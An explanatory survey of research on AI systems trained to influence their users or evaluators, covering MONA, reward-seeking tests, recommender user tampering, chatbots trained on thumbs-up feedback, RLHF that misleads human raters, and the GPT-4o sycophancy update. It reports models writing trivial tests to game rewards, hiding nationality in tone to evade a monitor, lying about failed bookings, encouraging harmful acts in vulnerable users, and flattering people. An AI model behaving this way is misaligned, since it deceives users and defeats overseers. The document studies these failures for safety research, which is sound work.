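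The researchers compared *MONA* with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests, so it earned high rewards for code that failed better tests. The model trained with *MONA* earned less reward but wrote better code. Both models tried writing very easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behaviour.

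In another task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then approve or reject the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalized this. With *MONA*, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

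The third task was a small grid world where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could earn the reward for both boxes, while agents with a one-step horizon did not. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

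### Costs and remaining incentives

An agent trained with *MONA* will probably not discover good strategies that its overseer cannot recognize. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. The *MONA* researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them. Developers can compromise by using a horizon of several steps. In the grid world, this tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

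*MONA* does not remove the incentive to influence others when doing so earns reward within one step, as when a flattering answer immediately wins approval. If the support assistant could persuade a user to close the ticket with a single message, it would still have an incentive to do so. *MONA* would help more with a plan that took several steps, such as gaining control of the user's account and later locking them out.

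The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its actions, and retraining the approver may not solve this. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots.

Basing approval on outcomes can bring back the original problem. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers gave the rewritten application to a separate, frozen model and based approval on that model's decision. The model being trained again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, this time to influence the frozen model. If an overseer approved the support assistant's messages because users later closed their tickets, the assistant would again gain from influencing those users.

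The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest another risk. If developers trained several agents with *MONA* and kept the ones with the best long-term outcomes, selecting them this way could reintroduce the incentives that the short horizon removed.

### Reward-seeking across tasks

So far, training has reinforced particular kinds of influence. A model might instead learn a more general habit of doing whatever it believes its grader will reward. It could then try a kind of influence that training had never reinforced, because it expected a reward.

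Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that graders preferred a certain coding style and developers preferred the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy used that style than the second. A positive gap means the model followed the graders' preference over the developers'.

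The gap tended to grow over the training run when the grader disagreed with either developers or users, but stayed close to zero when the disagreement did not involve a grader. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Another of their tests involves something closer to influence over other actors. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not complete its task without that tool. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty much more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. The experiment shows that these beliefs can affect whether a model deceives someone, but it does not show the model trying to change the grader's judgement.

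The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect.

One possible reason for such differences is the variety of training tasks. A trick that works in one task earns reward only there, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can earn reward in many tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even when it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. This is still a hypothesis about real systems.

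Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers could use it to look for what in training produces an unwanted trait, instead of only penalizing the behaviour when they see it.

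## Recommender systems that change what users want

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Companies have traditionally built recommenders to satisfy users' current tastes. But by 2022 YouTube, Meta and others had published work on training them by reinforcement learning, often to increase engagement over a longer period. A recommender trained to increase longer-term engagement can get more reward by changing what its users like.

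### Why changing a user can pay

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give several reasons why a recommender gets more engagement from users with some tastes than others. The service may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. The recommender can also more reliably show predictable users something they will click on.

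Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose also that each right-wing article irritates the reader, which multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.05. (The factor of 1.05 is invented.) A recommender has 30 articles to show. If all of them are left-wing, it can expect 12 clicks. If it shows 12 right-wing articles first, the reader's click rate on left-wing articles rises to about 72%, and the expected total is

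12 × 0.10 + 18 × 0.72 ≈ 14.1 clicks

A recommender rewarded only for the next click would never do this, because each right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3 at the start and by more as the reader's views harden.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls this strategy user tampering. Its causal diagram includes a variable for the interests that a user's clicks do not fully reveal. For example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. These interests lie on a causal path from recommendations to later clicks, as the opinions do in the example by Everitt and colleagues.

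Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can earn more reward by influencing those interests. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if there is some state s in which

π(s) ≠ π′(s)

Here π is the policy the recommender actually learned, and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences.

The second definition concerns behaviour, so we can apply it without knowing what the recommender is planning. Like the graphical criterion, it does not separate good influence from bad, so it would also cover a music service that played some jazz early on because listeners tend to grow fond of it. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can train a recommender on real people whose tastes never respond to what they see.

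User tampering differs from an agent's tampering with its own reward function because it makes clicks more likely without changing the reward for each click. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering therefore do not apply to user tampering. Several require that the user's hidden interests have no effect on what the agent observes, but a recommender needs evidence of those interests to learn what to recommend. Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward predicted clicks is the one remedy that might apply, but it has other difficulties.

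### A simulated political feed

To see whether an ordinary algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time. Each comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and each click earns a reward of 1. There are five kinds of user:

| User | Clicks on left-wing articles | Clicks on centrist articles | Clicks on right-wing articles |
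|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely, on average, to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Centrists do not change.

The recommender used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided the neural-network version that real services use because it might have learned a harmless policy even when tampering earned more reward.

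The trained recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user they were. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and with centrists it followed their existing tastes. If tastes were fixed, the recommender would have no reason to show right-wing articles to a user it had already identified as left-wing, so this behaviour fits the definition of exploiting user tampering. The same three phases appeared with kinds of user that were not in the training.

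Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned a similar total reward. Tampering therefore added little reward in this simulation, but the algorithm still converged on it each time they retrained it. This suggests that a company could sometimes give up tampering without losing much, but would have to do so deliberately.

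The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use this strategy when it exists. It can't show that the strategy exists on real services, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for how simulated users become polarized. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's positions, but describe their version as greatly simplified.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

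Carroll and colleagues propose that, before releasing a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change its users. Their method needs only records of what past users saw and chose.

A company first trains a neural network on those records to estimate a user's current preferences from their history. A separate formula, the choice model, converts those preferences into the probability that the user will choose each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. Nobody observes the preferences directly, so the method depends on the choice model being roughly right.

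The company can then simulate the new recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers some items, and the choice model picks one. The simulation adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process. Running this for many users forecasts how their tastes would change.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

A forecast of how preferences will change does not show whether the change is bad. Since good changes are hard to define, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they consider fairly unobjectionable and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is how preferences would change under random recommendations, which they use as a proxy for how people would change on their own.

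To measure the distance, they ask how much the user would have valued the same items with the safe preferences. If x is the chosen item and u the user's preferences, both written as lists of numbers, the engagement is x · u, which is high when the two match. The distance from a safe shift is the expected sum, over all steps, of

x · u_actual − x · u_safe

The training objective then rewards engagement under all three sets of preferences:

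x · u_actual + ν₁(x · u_initial) + ν₂(x · u_random)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine the strength of the penalty. Carroll and colleagues set both to 1, which is equivalent, apart from scale, to subtracting one third of each distance from the engagement. If a recommender turned a cooking enthusiast into a follower of celebrity gossip and then showed them gossip, it would score well on the first term but poorly on the second. It would also score poorly on the third, unless the user would have come to like gossip anyway.

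They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The users started with similar tastes and chose less randomly as their tastes approached either of two points. Recommenders could therefore gain by moving users there. The table gives total scores over a session when the recommenders trained directly on these users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
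|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users' tastes towards a single point. Users ended up choosing things that they would not have valued at all by their original standards. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts, but it also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it was about 30% for the long-horizon recommender, which a company that depends on engagement might not accept.

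They repeated the test with the learned user model because a company would have to train and evaluate its recommender on predicted users. A long-horizon recommender trained that way had a true sum of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model estimated 15.15 and 7.17. Its estimate for the recommender without the penalty was more than twice the true sum, but it still ranked the two correctly.

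Like the political feed, this simulation contained an incentive to manipulate because the researchers put one there. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which may take much more data to model. Even if the model is accurate, the penalty discourages welcome changes that are missing from the list of safe shifts. For example, someone might be glad that a recommender introduced them to opera, which they would never have discovered from a random feed.

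### Can ranking change real people?

Researchers have tested whether a recommender's ranking can change people, which is a separate question from whether training rewards the recommender for changing them. The experiments randomly change what real people see. Most concern politics, and many measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party's supporters. A common measure is a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

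Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for some users and adding more of them for others. Compared with a control group, users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party, and users who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in such feelings in the United States. Seeing fewer of these posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but this effect had disappeared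 by the final survey.

A longer experiment found a similarly small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 participants over six months. One method, for example, favoured posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from reliable sources. Together, the methods lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used these services on their phones received only part of the treatment.

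*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking X was using in summer 2023, whereas those two experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. After seven weeks, people who had switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed held views that were 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on several issues. Affective polarization did not change. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that these effects are small by convention but emerged in just seven weeks, and that many people have used such feeds for years.

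Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, possibly because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. Users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts would still appear in the chronological feed. This could explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on and off may also have had different effects because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

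In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that opposed it, while others got three that agreed and one that opposed. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives, for instance, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often. But the recommendations had almost no effect on opinions, although the experiments could reliably detect a change of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in one experiment.

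The average session lasted only 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out effects from months of viewing or on a few vulnerable people. Being assigned a liberal or conservative first video did detectably affect moderates' opinions. Videos could therefore persuade people in this setting, but changing the mix of recommendations afterwards added little.

There is good evidence that ranking can change people, but the measured effects are small and vary by outcome. Of these results, the change in followed accounts is the closest to user tampering, because it affects what a user will later see and click on.

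### Does a long horizon reward changing them?

A long-horizon recommender gains from changing people only if the changed users engage more. Both simulations assumed that they do. In a field experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X, whether they showed people more hostile posts or fewer. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the less polarizing rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These results give little reason to think that making people more hostile generally increases engagement.

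Real users also may not react the way Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users do. Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that changed people's feeds, for example by showing them more content from the other party, have found both increases and decreases in polarization.

Changing users in other ways may also be profitable. X's algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to it, and it also changed whom they followed. But posts in the algorithmic feed were already more popular, averaging 13,212 likes against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so users may have engaged more because the posts were more appealing. To measure how much changing users contributes to engagement, researchers would need to give everyone the same feed again after the experiment and compare how much each group clicked. The theoretical case that long-horizon training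 can reward changing users is strong, but there is little direct evidence of how large that reward is on real services.

### Have deployed recommenders learned to do it?

None of these experiments shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users in order to earn later clicks. X's feed changed people's views, but it could have done so just by showing posts that were popular at the time. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on the platform owner's preferences. In either case, the change in users would be a side effect rather than a means to reward.

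Studies of YouTube give some evidence against one version of the claim, that its recommender leads people towards ever more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts of recommended videos and found that extreme videos led to recommendations of slightly more moderate ones. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on another study, which found that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually choose. But YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so later studies can't establish what it did before. A recommender could also benefit from changes unrelated to extremism, such as a growing taste for whatever the service has most of.

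Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later experiments measured the effects of different rankings but did not compare training horizons. A platform could compare them by training two recommenders on the same data, one to maximize the next click and the other to maximize clicks over several months, and randomly assigning users to them. If tastes changed more under the second, and those changes led to more clicks, that would be evidence of user tampering. The platform would have to avoid choosing between versions of the short-horizon recommender by their long-run results, because of the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues found.

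## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot trained on its users' approval can be rewarded immediately for a flattering or dishonest answer, whereas a recommender that changes its users' tastes is rewarded for doing so only through their later clicks.

### Paid raters and thumbs-up

Most companies turn a language model into a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

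Chatbots have usually been trained on ratings from paid raters, but companies are increasingly interested in using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists three advantages: the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and the chatbot could learn to suit each person.

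That last advantage is also a risk. A chatbot generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and some chatbots keep a memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot trained on users' ratings can therefore learn which tricks work on which people.

Users may approve of a bad answer because it confirms what they already think, because its consequences haven't appeared yet, or because they can't see everything the chatbot did. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose. Feedback is gameable if a chatbot can win approval by harmful means, such as lying or flattery.

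### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot trains on feedback it can game. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different conversation openings in four settings.

In each round of training, the chatbot replied to a sample of these openings, and a language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up data because it does not need two answers to the same question. The updated chatbot then had new conversations, and the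 cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

In the *therapy-talk* setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as steal or start smoking again, and gave high ratings for encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling addiction who was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on not getting caught.

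In *booking-assistance*, users asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that, and they tended to give low ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

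In *action-advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The reward therefore depended on what users did as well as what they thought of the advice. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

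In *political-questions*, the chatbot learned to work out the user's opinion from the question and agree strongly with it, however extreme it was. The original model was already fairly sycophantic in this setting and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

The original model had behaved well in almost every conversation, apart from some of the action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can reinforce only answers that the model gives, and safety training had made harmful ones rare. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up the small differences that earn one harmless answer a higher rating than another. The same behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

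### When only 2% of users are gameable

Every user in those experiments gave gameable feedback, which is especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Profiles described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The independent users gave high ratings for good advice.

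Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others properly. The effect on gameable users showed little sign of weakening as their share fell.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a small share can be enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan raises the rating by one point if the user is gameable and lowers it by one point otherwise. If the chatbot encourages everyone, the average rating changes by

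0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

If the chatbot encourages only the gameable users, the average rises by 0.02. The gain is small, but no loss offsets it. Training can therefore favour targeting even a tiny minority if the chatbot can recognize them and is trained on enough examples.

The chatbot could also learn to target users by cues other than gullibility. In follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who preferred red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

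In another test, gameable users and other users began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Targeting gameable users can therefore also harm people whose feedback isn't gameable.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two published tests of sycophancy. One measures whether a model's answer to a quiz question changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether the model praises a poem, argument or solution more when the user says they like it. They also used a toxicity test in which the model completes unfinished sentences.

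The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The chatbot behaved harmfully only in response to certain cues, which the tests did not contain.

The harmful behaviour carried over from the training conversations to new topics within the same setting and sometimes to a different setting. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could recognize the open encouragement in the therapy conversations when it judged them directly, but often missed subtler nudges in the booking and action-advice settings.

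Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not settle the matter either. The researchers asked a therapy model, trained with 10% gameable users, to write out its private reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it reasoned that a restaurant owner needed a small dose of methamphetamine to keep his job. When the researchers replaced only the character traits in his profile, it advised him against the drug. A few of the written reasons openly described manipulating the user. These are not conclusive evidence of intent, because such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and because the researchers' prompt pressed the model very hard to explain its motives.

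### Safety data and vetoes

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour during training. The first was to add data from two public collections of safe and unsafe answers. This had little effect, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but did little to reduce the harm, so a developer who relied on those tests might think the problem was solved.

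The second was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations, so that the chatbot never learned from them as good examples. In three versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth, they used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

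In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. This happened even though the vetoing model could see the failed booking and had been told that users could not see it and that hiding an error was deceptive. A user who receives a false confirmation will probably find out eventually, but one who decides not to travel may never know that the booking failed.

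Vetoes can fail in two ways. In the booking and action-advice settings, the vetoing model missed many of the subtler nudges. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. If slightly more indulgent answers consistently get higher ratings, a model can learn to give answers more indulgent than any in its training data.

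### What simulated users can establish

The main limitation is that no real users took part. Testing each new version of the chatbot on real people would have been very expensive, and giving them harmful advice about drugs or violence would have been hard to justify. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that real booking tools don't always fail, and that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead reliably to better ratings. They aimed to show that these behaviours can emerge, not to estimate how common they are.

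They argue that the results still matter as long as a small minority of real users gives feedback like this in some situations. The 2% experiment supports that argument, but its minority had a recognizable profile and rated consistently. Real vulnerable users might be harder to identify, and the same person might reward flattery one day and honesty the next. The reward was also only the simulated user's rating, whereas companies usually combine several signals.

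The experiment also provides little evidence about long relationships with a chatbot. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training with one or two steps.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the training caused those incidents, because the same platforms may attract more vulnerable people.

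### Can a few biased users make a model less honest?

Targeted harm leaves most users unaffected, but gameable feedback might also make a chatbot less honest with everyone. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* with another small Llama model. They simulated therapy conversations with "benign" users and with "biased" users, who rewarded support for harmful wishes. They trained the model either to imitate the conversations users rated highest (supervised fine-tuning) or with KTO, which used both the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

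The researchers measured deception on a separate test, which checks whether a model's final answers contradict its own beliefs or reasoning. The original model's deception rate was 26.9%. After training, the rates were:

| Share of biased users | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

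Hu and colleagues conclude that the model becomes noticeably more deceptive when only 10% of users are biased, but the evidence for that threshold is weak. The deception rate is about three percentage points higher than after training on benign users alone, and it falls again when 20% of users are biased. The reported percentages imply that the test has only about 180 questions, so three points is about five answers. The increase with supervised fine-tuning at 50% and 100% biased users is more convincing.

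On another test, which pressures a model to misstate facts, the honesty score fell from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO when only 5% of users were biased. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 47.8 to 44.9. Some general loss of honesty therefore seems possible, but Hu and colleagues also relied on simulated users, and their results don't establish a reliable minimum share of biased users.

### Real evaluators who approved wrong answers

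An experiment with real people gives better evidence that RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on ChatbotArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage.

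In the second task, a model wrote computer programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Measure | Passage questions, specific reward | Passage questions, general reward | Programming |
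|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

The trained models defended wrong answers by inventing more convincing evidence, quoting selectively and arguing more consistently. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had a mistake that was easy to find.

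Several checks suggest that training caused the change. The evaluators didn't know which model had written an answer, and they spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. Most evaluators made more errors when judging those answers, so the result wasn't due to a few people who were easily misled. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

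The setting was much less personal than a therapy conversation, because evaluators judged facts and code and the models had no information about them as individuals. Wen and colleagues note that the time limits and yes-or-no judgements may have affected the results, and that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. But the evaluators were real people with a financial incentive to be right, and nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception.

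### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with other changes including new ways of using memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

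In an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This supports the idea that approval can push a real chatbot towards sycophancy, but the assessment did not isolate how much of the change the thumbs-up reward caused. OpenAI's first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes on the company's forum, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

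OpenAI's checks before the release had also relied partly on approval. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up ratings and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Releasing whichever model users approve of most is an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, even if the developer keeps thumbs-up data out of training.

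OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, welcomed the explanation. But in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data in the reward at all, because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

### How people rate disempowering conversations

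*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for potentially harmful influence in real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and researchers did not read users' private messages.

They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, for instance by agreeing with a conspiracy theory. It might make moral judgements for them, such as declaring their partner toxic. Or it might take over decisions and actions that should reflect the person's own values, for instance by writing all their romantic messages.

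Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. The pattern was similar across topics, so it can't be explained just by people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships.

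This doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering parts. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, if users had clearly disliked the disempowering answers, they should have rated those conversations lower.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgements and regretted it. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and later felt the words weren't their own. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Most of these users still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain.

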